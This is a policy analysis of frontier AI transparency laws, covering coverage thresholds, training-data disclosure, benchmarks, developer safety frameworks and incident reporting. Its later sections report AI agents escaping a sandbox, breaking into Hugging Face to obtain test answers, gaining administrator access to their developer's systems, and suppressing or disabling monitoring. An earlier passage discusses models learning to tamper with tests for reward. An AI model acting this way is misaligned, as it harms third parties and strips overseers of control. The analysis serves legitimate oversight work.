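| Research spending | Usually, from its budget | Fairly, once the law defines AI research | Auditors can; the public mostly can't | Mostly, but it misses cheap, capable models | Little near the line, a great deal for the largest developers |
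| Measured capability | No, because results come during or after training | No, because testers must choose tasks, tools and inference compute | Yes, with access to the model | Yes, if testers keep the tests current | Little if developers test themselves |
| Rank | No, because it depends on rivals | Only if the measure is simple | Only with figures from every developer | Only if the measure does | Little near the cut-off, a great deal for the leaders |
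| Designation | No, because an official decides | For developers, but not for the official | Yes, if the official publishes reasons | Yes, if the criteria are broad | Mainly lawyers and lobbying |
| Anthropic's combination | Usually | Less than a single test | Partly, from compute records and audited accounts | For perhaps two years, because of the compute condition | Little near 10^25, more for models well above it |

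Research spending does best on the three Californian criteria, and it would remain a workable test through most changes in training methods. Its main weakness is that it misses dangerous models that are cheap to develop, which designation handles better than any fixed threshold. The two therefore work well together, with a spending test covering the obvious companies automatically and an official adding the exceptions.

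### Five hard cases

A ten-person company that distils a leading model by collecting its public answers would be too small for a spending test, Anthropic's combination or a top-five list to cover. A capability test would cover the company if someone ran it, and an official could designate the company after learning that it existed. Anthropic also proposes a channel for developers to report attempts to copy their models, which could help the official find such companies.

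Ball and Ramakrishnan would cover a rich company with no frontier model as soon as it planned to spend $1 billion on general-purpose AI, before it had trained anything. Such a company may already hold research worth stealing, even if covering it at that point seems early. SB 53 does not cover a developer until it starts training a large enough model. No test should cover a company that spends the same $1 billion on choosing which advertisements to show people, but a spending test would exclude it only if the law defined AI research carefully.

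A law can easily cover subsidiaries if it adds up the figures for the whole group, as SB 53 does for revenue. An independent spin-off is harder to cover. If 30 senior researchers leave to start their own company, they may know how to build a leading model but have almost no revenue or spending in their first year. Counting planned spending helps, because the law would then cover the company once it budgeted $1 billion for the year ahead.

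An open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, may become more dangerous after other people modify it. An entity test still covers the original developer, but it covers the people who modify the model only if they are large companies themselves. A capability test would in theory apply to every modified version, and there could be thousands. New York's and California's laws put duties only on developers, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes, so a company that only hosts a modified model has none. Designation looks like the best option for these models because an official can focus on the few versions that add a serious danger.

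Finally, a model might keep learning after its release. A compute test works poorly here, because counting all the compute the model uses while running would eventually bring in many ordinary models, and counting none of it would ignore the learning. A capability test result from release day would soon be out of date, so testers would have to repeat the test. A spending test doesn't depend on when training ends, so the developer stays covered throughout.

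### What lawmakers have chosen

Most American lawmakers still start from a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The federal FRONTIER Act is a bipartisan House bill drawn from the broader Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, July 2026). As introduced, it uses the 10^26 threshold and puts heavier duties on larger developers (Restrepo, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, 2026). Scott Franklin, one of its Republican sponsors, said it would focus on a "handful of companies" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The draft of the broader act measured size by revenue, including that of affiliates. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* gives the cut-offs as $50 million for a frontier developer and $500 million for a large one.

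Unlike SB 53, the FRONTIER Act would let officials adjust its thresholds by regulation. That would make it easier to fix, but it would start with the same gap as the state laws. A developer whose models all stayed below 10^26 operations would have no obligations, however large the developer was. California's November recommendations would fix the revenue test but apparently leave this gap, since a developer would still need a model above the compute threshold to be covered.

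Uniform definitions can reduce compliance costs. The Reason Foundation argues that if five or ten more states write their own, developers will face a growing patchwork of tests that is expensive to follow. Section 22757.14 also requires the Department of Technology to align its recommendations with any definition in federal law, to the extent consistent with SB 53's purposes. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act with its present threshold, the department would have to recommend keeping 10^26 unless it concluded that the number no longer served those purposes. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took less compute than that would be a good reason to conclude so.

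## What developers must disclose

Drafters of a transparency law must decide what the developers it covers have to disclose. They can write a rule that lists specific facts, such as the size of a model's training data. They can adopt a general principle that developers must report whatever matters to the reader. Or they can require developers to write down their own safety procedures, publish them and follow them. This third option combines a rule that the document must exist with a lot of freedom over what goes into it.

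In 2003, Cary Coglianese and David Lazer used the term "management-based regulation" for laws that make companies plan and follow their own procedures. American seafood processors, for example, must work out where their products could become contaminated, decide how to control the danger at each point and record what they did. Coglianese and Lazer thought this approach suited industries in which companies differ too much for one set of instructions and officials can't easily measure the results. Both conditions apply to frontier AI. The main risk is that a company writes a plan for show, so officials have to be able to tell a good plan from a bad one.

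A 2007 study by the economist Lori Bennear found some evidence that requiring companies to plan works. Among about 31,000 American factories, those in states that required pollution-prevention plans cut their toxic releases more than the others did. But the factories also had to report their releases each year to a public federal register, so outsiders could see whether the plans achieved anything, and no comparable figure exists for catastrophic risk from AI.

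### Deciding what matters

Securities law has the longest record of using a general test of what matters. Information is material if a reasonable investor would care about it, but this is hard to judge for something that may never happen. The US Supreme Court addressed this problem in *Basic v. Levinson* in 1988. Basic, which made materials for the steel industry, began merger talks with another company in 1976. It publicly denied the talks three times before agreeing to a sale at $46 a share in December 1978. Shareholders who had sold at lower prices after the denials then sued.

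Basic wanted a bright line under which merger talks would not be material until the two sides had agreed on a price and structure. The court refused. It accepted that a bright line is easier to follow, but this one would have excluded information that investors plainly care about. Courts should instead weigh how likely the event is against how much it would matter:

expected effect = probability × magnitude

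Suppose a company is worth $1 billion. It has a 10% chance of a merger that would add $300 million to its value, and a 60% chance of winning a contract worth $2 million. The merger's expected effect is $30 million, or 3% of the company's value, while the contract's is $1.2 million, or about 0.1%. The merger talks are probably material even though they will probably fail, and the contract probably isn't.

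The court gave no percentage at which an expected effect becomes material, and companies have tried to supply their own cut-offs. In 1999, the SEC's staff warned them not to assume that an accounting error was immaterial just because it was under 5%. In 2011, the drug company Matrixx argued that it could ignore reports of people losing their sense of smell after using its cold remedy, because there were too few to be statistically significant. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that argument. An AI developer might make a similar one about a handful of strange incidents during testing.

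An American company can usually keep quiet about a material fact unless a specific requirement covers it or its silence makes another statement misleading. The EU, with some exceptions, requires listed companies to publish information as soon as possible if it is likely to move their share price. SB 53 is closer to the American approach. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it doesn't require developers to tell the public everything important they know.

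The test would also be harder to apply to AI. If a developer thinks there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a model will help someone kill 10,000 people, the expected number of deaths is one. If the developer puts the chance at 1 in 10 million, the expected number is 0.001. No outsider can show which estimate is right, and the developer has a reason to prefer the lower one. In a securities case, a court can at least look at how the share price moved when the news came out.

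### What companies told investors about their workers

In 2020, the SEC adopted a loosely worded rule requiring companies to describe their "human capital" if this was material to understanding the business. The description had to include the number of employees and any measures or objectives the company focused on in managing them. Previously, companies had to report only the number of employees in their workforce. The SEC did not define human capital or choose the measures, because it thought both would vary by industry and change over time. People make the same argument for writing AI laws as principles.

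Amit Batish and colleagues, writing for Stanford's business school in 2021, found that most of the early disclosures were boilerplate. Companies seldom gave figures and said almost nothing about how much they invested in their workers. In surveys of large companies, the law firm Gibson Dunn found that the topics and level of detail varied widely. Many companies discussed diversity and training, but far fewer said how many employees had left. The number of employees, the one figure the SEC had specified, remained the easiest to compare.

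Investors got more information than before, and some companies took the duty seriously. But a company that didn't focus on staff turnover didn't have to report it, even if turnover was its biggest problem. In 2022, a group of academics and former officials petitioned the SEC to require specific figures on labor costs.

The wording was adaptable, but that did not always help readers. In early 2025, after the Trump administration turned against diversity programs, many large companies cut diversity information from their annual reports, even though the rule had not changed. Investors who had been following those figures could no longer find them there.

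The SEC had planned to propose more specific requirements but dropped them from its agenda in 2025. In January 2026, its chairman, Paul Atkins, invited comments on a broader revision meant to remove immaterial disclosures. The revision may shorten annual reports, but it would not by itself make their descriptions of workers easier to compare.

### Two lists of facts about training data

Two AI laws list what developers must reveal about their training data. The EU's AI Act requires a summary of training content that follows a template the European Commission issued in July 2025. California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post 12 kinds of information. *Exploring California's Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act* (Sharron, Agarwal and Fattal, 2026) points out that the California law also covers companies that substantially modify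 or fine-tune someone else's model.

Suppose a developer trains a model on four things:

- 12 trillion tokens of web pages and books
- 3 trillion tokens of text written by its own older model
- 200,000 programming and mathematics tasks for reinforcement learning, with software that scores the attempts
- 50 million answers from a rival's chatbot.

Both laws would produce a fairly useful description of the web pages and books. They do much less well with the other three.

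| Required information | Which law | What it reveals about the newer methods |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets and their sources | Both | Where the tasks and the rival's answers came from, if the developer treats them as datasets |
| Web domains that supplied the most content | EU | Almost nothing |
| Amount of data | Both | A figure that depends on what the developer counts |
| Copyright and licenses | Both, in different ways | Little about books that an older model learned from |
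| Personal information | California | Little about people described in the older model's training data |
| Cleaning and processing | California; the EU asks about illegal content and copyright opt-outs | Perhaps that a model filtered the data |
| Dates of collection | Both, with more detail in California | Little about text that the model produces during training |
| Synthetic data | Both | In the EU, which models wrote it; in California, whether the developer used any |

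The amount of data is especially misleading for reinforcement learning. If the model attempts each of the 200,000 tasks 1,000 times and writes 10,000 tokens per attempt, it produces 2 trillion tokens, and the scores on those attempts determine how its weights change. The developer could report 200,000 data points or 2 trillion tokens. The European template would hide the difference because it uses very wide bands, and the web pages and books already exceed 10 trillion tokens, where the highest band for text starts.

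The two laws treat synthetic data differently. The EU requires a provider to name the general-purpose models that generated it, if they are on the market. A reader can look up the summaries for those models and perhaps find out which books they were trained on. AB 2013 only requires a developer to state whether it used synthetic data generation, and explaining why is optional. The law defines synthetic data generation as using "seed data" to create artificial data with some of the same statistical characteristics. This definition describes a common way to make artificial medical records, but it fits poorly when a model writes a textbook chapter from a one-line instruction.

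A developer that trained on a rival's answers might not want to admit it. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use its models' output to build competing ones. They also warn that developers may comply with disclosure laws by using descriptions as vague as "publicly available online content". A developer could easily use a phrase like that to avoid revealing the 50 million answers.

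Neither law requires developers to disclose what they rewarded in training. Two developers could use the same 200,000 tasks, with one giving full marks to any program that passes the tests and the other deducting marks if the model passed by tampering with the tests. The first developer's model may learn to cheat, but the two disclosures could be identical. Shen and colleagues point out that developers can also correct bias from an unrepresentative dataset by giving some examples more weight in training, and that no transparency requirement covers this when they do it through the training algorithm.

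The European template should still apply if developers start releasing models that keep learning, because it covers every stage of training. It excludes material that a model looks up while in use, unless the model learns from it. Providers must also update the summary at least every six months if they continue training on new data.

### Three ways a disclosure can fail

Even an accurate disclosure may be of little use. Shen and colleagues describe three gaps between data disclosure laws and their supporters' goals.

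A specification gap means that the law requires developers to disclose the wrong information. A novelist who wants to know whether a developer trained on her book can't find out from a statement that some of the data was under copyright. She would need a way to submit the book and get a yes or no answer, which no current law requires developers to provide. Kochetkov (2026) similarly concludes in *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* that the European summary is the only routine source of information for copyright holders, but suits a regulator's oversight better than their needs.

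Nobody makes sure the disclosures are true. AB 2013 doesn't put any agency in charge of enforcement, which will probably rely on California's general unfair competition law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. A developer that admits to using copyrighted books may face a far more expensive lawsuit from their authors, so it has a good reason to be vague. The EU can impose much larger fines, but its officials would still find it hard to verify a summary without seeing the data.

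Food labels have had the same problem, although people often cite them as a model for AI. Shen and colleagues cite random samples from 1994 in which the labels on 48% of products were wrong about vitamin A and C content. The two federal agencies responsible later stopped random sampling. Between 1998 and 2008, the Food and Drug Administration won only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

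An impact gap occurs when true information changes nothing. If every good model was trained on copyrighted text, a customer who objects has no good alternative. Most people won't read a long list of data sources, so Shen and colleagues would write disclosures for journalists, researchers and nonprofits who can interpret them. They also recommend a common format, which the EU has and California lacks.

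Much of this argument rests on comparisons with other industries because both AI laws are so new. But the specification gap is clear from their wording alone, and better enforcement would not close it. California could check every developer's answer about synthetic data and still have only a yes or no from each.

### Naming a particular test

Legislators might also want developers to publish their models' scores on a particular benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks for comparing models. This would avoid the main problem with the human capital rule, because every developer would report the same thing. But benchmarks become less useful over time.

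Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, describe this with a simple model. Leaving out some details, a model's score on a benchmark is

score = true quality + bias + noise ÷ validity

Bias includes the advantage a model gets from having seen the questions in training. Validity is how well the benchmark still tells the best models apart. A question adds the most validity when its difficulty is close to what those models can manage, and it adds less if it has leaked. As models improve, easy questions stop distinguishing between them.

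Suppose one model is truly 4 points better than another. When validity is 1, the noise is typically about 2 points, and the benchmark will usually rank them correctly. If validity falls to 0.25, the noise grows to 8 points and the ranking is not much better than a guess, but the scores would look just as precise in a developer's report.

The model is based on assumptions rather than measurements, but there is evidence that the problem is common. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports on an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks, 29 of which showed high or very high saturation. The rate was 54.5% for benchmarks more than five years old and 42.9% for those less than two years old, a difference that was not statistically significant. The figure for newer benchmarks is more worrying for legislators because a law could easily take two years to pass and implement.

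*Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) finds that the field has no established norms for retiring or revising benchmarks, and that safety benchmarks can drift away from the harms they were meant to measure as people use AI in new ways.

Lawmakers should also be careful about which parts of a test they make public. Esposito and Zhang argue that publishing the questions makes a benchmark lose its usefulness faster, because developers can train on them. Publishing the procedure has the opposite effect, and it lets outsiders see who wrote the questions, how the testers checked for leaks and whether the best models have already reached the top score.

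The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but doesn't name any benchmark. This wording will still apply when tests and training methods change, but it lets a provider choose tests on which its model does well. A regulator could limit that freedom by keeping a short list of tests outside the statute, where it can replace them quickly.

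### Frameworks that developers write themselves

SB 53's frontier AI frameworks are a form of management-based regulation. A large developer must describe how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks, uses outside assessors and handles seven other topics. Almost none of this depends on how the developer trains its models. One exception is security, which covers unreleased model weights but not stolen training methods.

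Developers write their own safety frameworks, and a vague framework is easier to comply with. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Many of the frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. Developers also define their own danger levels, such as OpenAI's "Critical", and usually decide whether a model has reached them.

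These scores depend on demanding criteria, and the companies published their frameworks before SB 53 took effect. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54%, which is better evidence than the scores themselves that the companies could do more. SB 53 may even discourage them from doing more, because the state can penalize a developer for breaking its own framework, so each additional promise adds legal risk.

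Developers can also weaken or withdraw their commitments. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions of frameworks by seven developers. Of the material changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Zhu also checked whether someone who read only the developer's account of a revision would learn about each change. For 64% of changes, the account did not make clear what had changed, in which direction, or both. For 30%, it did not even mention the general type of commitment.

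Some of the changes were substantial:

- Google DeepMind had defined one danger level as speeding up AI research substantially, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020–2024. The new version dropped the number and the dates, while the announcement described the levels as "sharpened".
- OpenAI had promised to keep enabling outside research and government access. This became a discretionary clause about outside evaluation, and none of the 12 items in its list of changes mentioned it.
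- Anthropic removed its promise to pause development unilaterally, and explained why at length. It did not mention dropping a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.
- xAI weakened a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. It published no account of that revision or of three others.

Another change missing from OpenAI's list is a new footnote under which a model distilled, fine-tuned or compressed from one below its "High" danger level will ordinarily need no additional safety measures. The footnote assumes that such a model won't be much more dangerous than the original. That was usually reasonable when fine-tuning made small adjustments, but reinforcement learning can now add a great deal of ability to an existing model. Changes in training can therefore make a company's framework outdated, as they can with a statute.

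Zhu's figures need some caution. Zhu was the only human to classify the changes, with help from several versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the coders often disagreed about whether a change was fully or only partly announced. The finding that developers hide bad news is sensitive to that distinction. Developers failed to fully announce 70% of weakened commitments and 52% of strengthened ones, but the shares they didn't announce even partly were nearly equal, at 33% and 30%. A weaker commitment may also be a sensible correction. Some of these documents may not be the ones that bind a developer under SB 53, since Anthropic, for example, keeps a separate framework for legal compliance.

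Even so, the study exposes a flaw in SB 53. The law requires developers to justify a material change, but they can explain their reasons without listing what changed. Developers failed to fully announce 60% of the changes in the three revisions before the law took effect and 67% in the five afterwards. That is too few revisions to show that the law made no difference, but there is no sign of improvement.

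Zhu proposes that developers list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. A marked-up copy of the old text would provide much of this information automatically, and Anthropic has published one for five of its seven revisions. The rule is worth having because it takes very little work to follow, an official can check it by comparing two documents, and it works however developers train their models.

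In the Carnegie Endowment's report *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues count a framework's level of detail, like the choice of which companies to cover, among the early decisions with lasting effects. As they describe SB 53, government trusts companies to design their own safety practices, because the companies have most of the expertise, and then verifies what they claim. On that reasoning, a framework should be detailed enough for an official to tell whether the developer followed it. An official could not check "We will test our models thoroughly", but could check "Before each release, a team that did not train the model will spend at least two weeks looking for ways to misuse it." The second commitment would also still make sense if the developer stopped pretraining. Detail about who acts and when will generally last longer than detail about technical methods.

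According to the Governor of California, the November recommendations propose that the state set baseline standards instead of leaving them to developers. A developer could then revise its framework but not go below the state's minimum.

### Rewriting one field

A training data field shows what drafters gain and lose by describing a purpose instead of a method. A typical version might read:

*List the datasets used in training the model.*

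A version based on the purpose of the field would be:

*Describe every source of information or feedback that shaped the model's behavior.*

The developer with the 200,000 tasks would have to reveal quite different things under the two versions.

| What the developer used | "Datasets used in training" | "Every source of information or feedback" |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages and books | Covered | Covered |
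| Text from its older model | Probably covered | Covered |
| Answers from a rival's chatbot | Probably covered | Covered |
| Reinforcement learning tasks | Arguable | Covered |
| Software or models that score the attempts | Probably not covered | Covered |
| Notes a product stores about a user | Not covered | Unclear |
| Test results that led engineers to change the training | Not covered | Unclear |

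Most importantly, the new wording would let readers see how the developer scored the model's attempts, so they could tell a developer that punishes tampering with tests from one that doesn't. It would also cover a model that keeps learning from its users, because it doesn't depend on when training ends.

But it is hard to say what counts as having "shaped" a model's behavior, because almost everything an engineer does affects it, including reading a customer's complaint and deciding to fix the problem. A cautious developer might list thousands of sources, making the important ones hard to find. A less cautious one could leave out the rival's answers and argue that they made no difference. An official might have to retrain the model without them to prove otherwise, which would be extremely expensive.

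Drafters could replace "shaped the model's behavior" with "used to change the model's weights". The new wording is much easier to check and settles the two unclear cases by excluding them, but it again ties the field to one technology. If developers began to improve their models mainly through stored notes instead of changes to the weights, the field would omit most of what mattered.

A better fix is to keep the broad wording and add a minimum list. A developer's disclosure would have to cover at least material made by people, output from other models, tasks and how the developer scored them, and people's ratings of the model's answers. An official could check these four entries quickly, while the broad wording would cover methods nobody has thought of yet. The list would also give developers fair notice of what the regulator expects.

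The human capital rule suggests that if the law required only the purpose of each source, developers would write boilerplate such as "to improve reasoning", which would be true of nearly every source. Shen and colleagues mention a stronger form of disclosure, in which developers provide samples of the data from each phase of training. For reinforcement learning, that could mean publishing a few tasks that the developer no longer uses, with the model's attempts and the scores they received. Boilerplate is much harder to write when the reader can see an example. The developer could still choose flattering examples, so it would be better for a regulator to pick them at random.

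Copyright holders would still need a separate field, because a novelist can't learn from a description of every kind of feedback whether the developer used her book. The minimum list would also go out of date eventually, but without much harm. If a developer one day writes "none" next to material made by people, readers will still learn something important about how it trains its models.

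## When a disclosure falls due: incidents and models used only inside a company

Even a complete disclosure is of little use if it comes too late for anyone to act on it. Under the state AI laws, public release and harm trigger most deadlines. A developer must publish its transparency report by the time it releases a new model, and most accidents become reportable only once they have injured someone or caused enormous damage.

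These triggers suit a developer that trains a model, tests it briefly and then sells it, because the model is used mostly after release. Frontier developers increasingly don't work that way. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that developers will probably use their best models themselves before customers can, sometimes with fewer safeguards. As AI does more of the work of building new models, a model may be used for its most important work inside the company and never be sold.

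### What happened in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, including the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. It had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from attacking computer systems, to measure their full ability. It ran them in a sandbox, a closed test environment that is supposed to have no access to the open internet. The models escaped, worked out that Hugging Face might have the test answers, and broke into its systems to get them, though nobody had told them to attack another company.

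Hugging Face stopped the attack and announced on July 16 that an AI agent had broken in. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) said that the agent ran on its models. The next week it added that one of them was a research prototype it had never meant to release. A disclosure duty that starts at release would therefore never have applied to that prototype, the most capable model involved.

Accounts differ on who noticed first. OpenAI's post says its own security team discovered the activity. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, says that by OpenAI's own account the company learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days later. The difference matters because the legal deadlines start when a developer discovers an incident or has good reason to believe one has occurred. If OpenAI found out on July 16,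 California's 15 days would have ended on July 31. Had New York's law been in force, its 72 hours would have ended on July 19, two days before OpenAI told the public. Both deadlines apply only if the event counts as a critical safety incident.

### Applying the legal definition

California, New York and Illinois have identical definitions of a critical safety incident, with four categories. Arnold and Llerena applied each category to the Hugging Face incident.

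Three of the categories require actual harm. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if someone is hurt or killed, and harm from a catastrophic risk must pass the laws' threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion. The Hugging Face incident looks like an obvious case of losing control of a model, but it injured nobody.

Winshell reported in 2025 that California's legislators had narrowed mandatory reporting of hacking to cases of physical harm, while New York's bill at the time required a report even when serious harm was only possible.

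The fourth category needs no injury, but it has several conditions, and an event must meet all of them:

- **The model used deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring.** The models did get past OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers. But they may simply have used every means available, and the early public accounts did not show whether they had tried to hide it.
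- **This happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior.** OpenAI was running an evaluation, but it was testing for hacking skill in a closed environment. It was not trying to provoke deception or an attack on a real company, so the event arguably meets this condition.
- **The event demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk."** Arnold and Llerena think this is the hardest condition to satisfy. Better hacking ability adds to the potential for catastrophe, but so do most improvements in a model, and a break-in with limited financial damage is a long way from mass casualties.

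Requiring an event to meet several uncertain conditions makes a report much less likely than requiring it to meet only one. Suppose a developer's lawyers think there is a 60% chance that an event meets each of these three conditions, and that the conditions are independent. The chance that it meets all three is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. The lawyers could advise the developer that it probably doesn't have to report, even though each condition is probably met.

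Arnold and Llerena also object that the definition in these laws requires someone to determine whether a model was deceptive or how much risk it posed before a report is due, when officials often need the report to find that out. That is a serious flaw in a law whose aim, according to Ziosi and colleagues, is to produce evidence about AI risks for future policy. Even when a report is due, it needs little more than the date and a short summary.

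A later event fits the fourth category better. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off. That is close to what the deception condition describes, but someone would still have to show that it materially increased catastrophic risk.

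### Disagreement about why SB 53 did not apply

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the Hugging Face incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The state's wording could refer to any part of the definition, and others have given different reasons.

KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* blames the harm requirement and says the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. The second claim is probably too strong, because the exclusion covers an evaluation designed to bring out deception, and this one was designed to measure hacking ability.

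Anthropic's Sam McCandlish has instead blamed reliance on the compute threshold, and says California's November review reached the same conclusion. The main proposals the governor listed from that review include broader incident reporting, but none is about compute.

The compute threshold could have affected whether the July incident was reportable, because the fourth category applies only to a frontier model. OpenAI was very likely a frontier developer. In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment reported that outside analysts put only a few models above the threshold, including some from OpenAI. But that is little evidence about the two models in the incident, and outsiders don't know how much compute either took. If both were below the threshold, the incident could not have been reportable, even if it had caused a death.

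Still, the harm requirement is the safer explanation. Even if both models were above the threshold, nobody was injured, and OpenAI could have disputed each condition in the fourth category. Mission Local found that SB 53 also did not cover similar break-ins by models from Anthropic and Meta, or an incident in May in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website. The compute threshold explains all of these cases only if every model involved was below 10^26, which is possible but would be a bigger coincidence than nobody being hurt. Lowering the threshold would therefore probably not have produced a report.

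### OpenAI's "Critical" level

OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework might also have applied. It sets levels of danger for several kinds of ability, and the highest is "Critical". According to Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*, a model reaches this level for hacking if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI promised to "halt further development" of such a model until it had specified good enough safeguards.

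Several outside experts thought the July models had probably reached this level. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, said the models would meet the threshold on a plain reading of the text, because they had worked over a weekend without human help and tried different ways into Hugging Face. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI asked whether OpenAI disputed this. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the event was not Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

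Johnson also identified a loophole in the framework, which refers to flaws "of all severity levels". It was unclear whether the flaws the models had used were varied or serious enough to meet that description. A strict reader could say that a model must show it can find the most severe flaws, such as those that give an attacker complete control of an operating system.

OpenAI had relied on the exact wording of its framework before. In February, experts claimed that it had used GPT-5.3-Codex internally without safeguards that the framework required for a model with "High" hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if the model could also work on its own for long periods, and said this model had not shown that ability. The July models reportedly worked on their own for days, so OpenAI would find that defense hard to use again.

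OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the July models were Critical, and said it was conducting a review. In August, it announced that an upcoming model called Astra had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks and that the company had paused some internal work until it could add stronger security (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The announcement shows that OpenAI was willing to use the category even when that meant pausing its own work. It doesn't settle whether the July models had already reached the threshold, in which case the pause came a month late.

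SB 53's injury requirement failed because it clearly did not cover the event. Better enforcement would not have helped, but outsiders could identify the gap within days and propose new wording. The Critical level did cover the event on a natural reading, but OpenAI wrote the text, interpreted it and chose when to announce the result, and the experts could not require it to answer their questions.

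SB 53 makes some of a developer's published promises binding. In September, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken one with its Astra releases by failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). An official can check whether a document exists far more easily than whether a flaw was severe enough to require disclosure.

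### OpenAI's request and California's lawsuit

On August 21, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for serious incidents and strengthen security throughout development. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* quotes the proposed definition, which covers conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise its confidential information.

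This wording would have covered the Hugging Face incident. It requires neither injury nor deception, and the word "could" would include failed attacks. But it applies only when the victim is a third party. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI's experimental agents also broke into the company's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems. The proposed definition would exclude that break-in, although a model that can take over its developer's systems may be harder to control afterwards.

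Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra costs could create a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller rivals. OpenAI had made a similar argument about small companies when it opposed state rules a year earlier. The concern is reasonable, but a legislature could reduce it by limiting the monitoring duty to large frontier developers, as SB 53 does with most of its duties. The request also came in the last days of the legislative session, and the governor's November recommendations still included broader incident reporting.

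On November 16, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI. The complaint's title page cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, both much older than SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents were escaping, and endangered others by using a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has found. It also said it had published technical and independent reports on the incident.

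The state wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from them. The state also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If each of those counted as one violation, the penalty would be only about $200,000 per defendant, though a court might count violations another way, such as by the number of people misled. The court order and the loss of profits are probably the larger threat to OpenAI.

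As in Lehman's case, a broad duty not to mislead people may apply where a specific rule does not. But a lawsuit is a slow way to get information. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages, and four months after the attack the state still lacked a full list of incidents.

Pennsylvania is not among the three states with a frontier AI law, but it joined a coalition of 15 states that demanded information from OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says that OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July. OpenAI says it never intended to release the prototype. If officials and a developer can disagree about what "released" means, basing a deadline on that word is risky.

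### Other events that could start the clock

Suppose a developer starts using a new model internally on February 1. On May 10, the model gets out of a test environment but does no damage. On July 10, it breaks into another company's systems and copies some files. The developer notices both events at once, and it never releases the model. When outsiders first hear about the model depends on what starts the duty:

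| What starts the duty | First report due |
|---|---|
| Public release | Never |
| Injury, death or $1 billion in damage | Never |
| The end of each quarter, for models in internal use | March 31 |
| Any unexpected failure of containment, within 72 hours | May 13 |
| A break-in at another company, within 72 hours | July 13 |

Arnold and Llerena would base incident reports on what is most likely to change the public's or government's understanding of risk. That would include unexpected events, signs of advanced ability in areas such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security. They think a broad category is fair if each report is short, and would keep narrow categories for duties that take more work.

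The word "unexpected" could give developers an excuse not to report some incidents, though. Bonta's complaint calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable". If that is right, a developer could argue that it didn't have to report the attack because it should have expected it. Arnold and Llerena mostly avoid this problem by also counting security failures, which are reportable whether or not anyone expected them.

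Regular reports on internal models don't depend on anyone recognizing an incident. They also work under every change in training methods, because they are due on fixed dates whether or not the developer has finished training. The evaluation group METR has argued that they remove the temptation to rush an assessment before a launch. SB 53's quarterly summaries already provide some of this reporting, but they cover only the assessments a developer has made, so a developer that makes few can report little.

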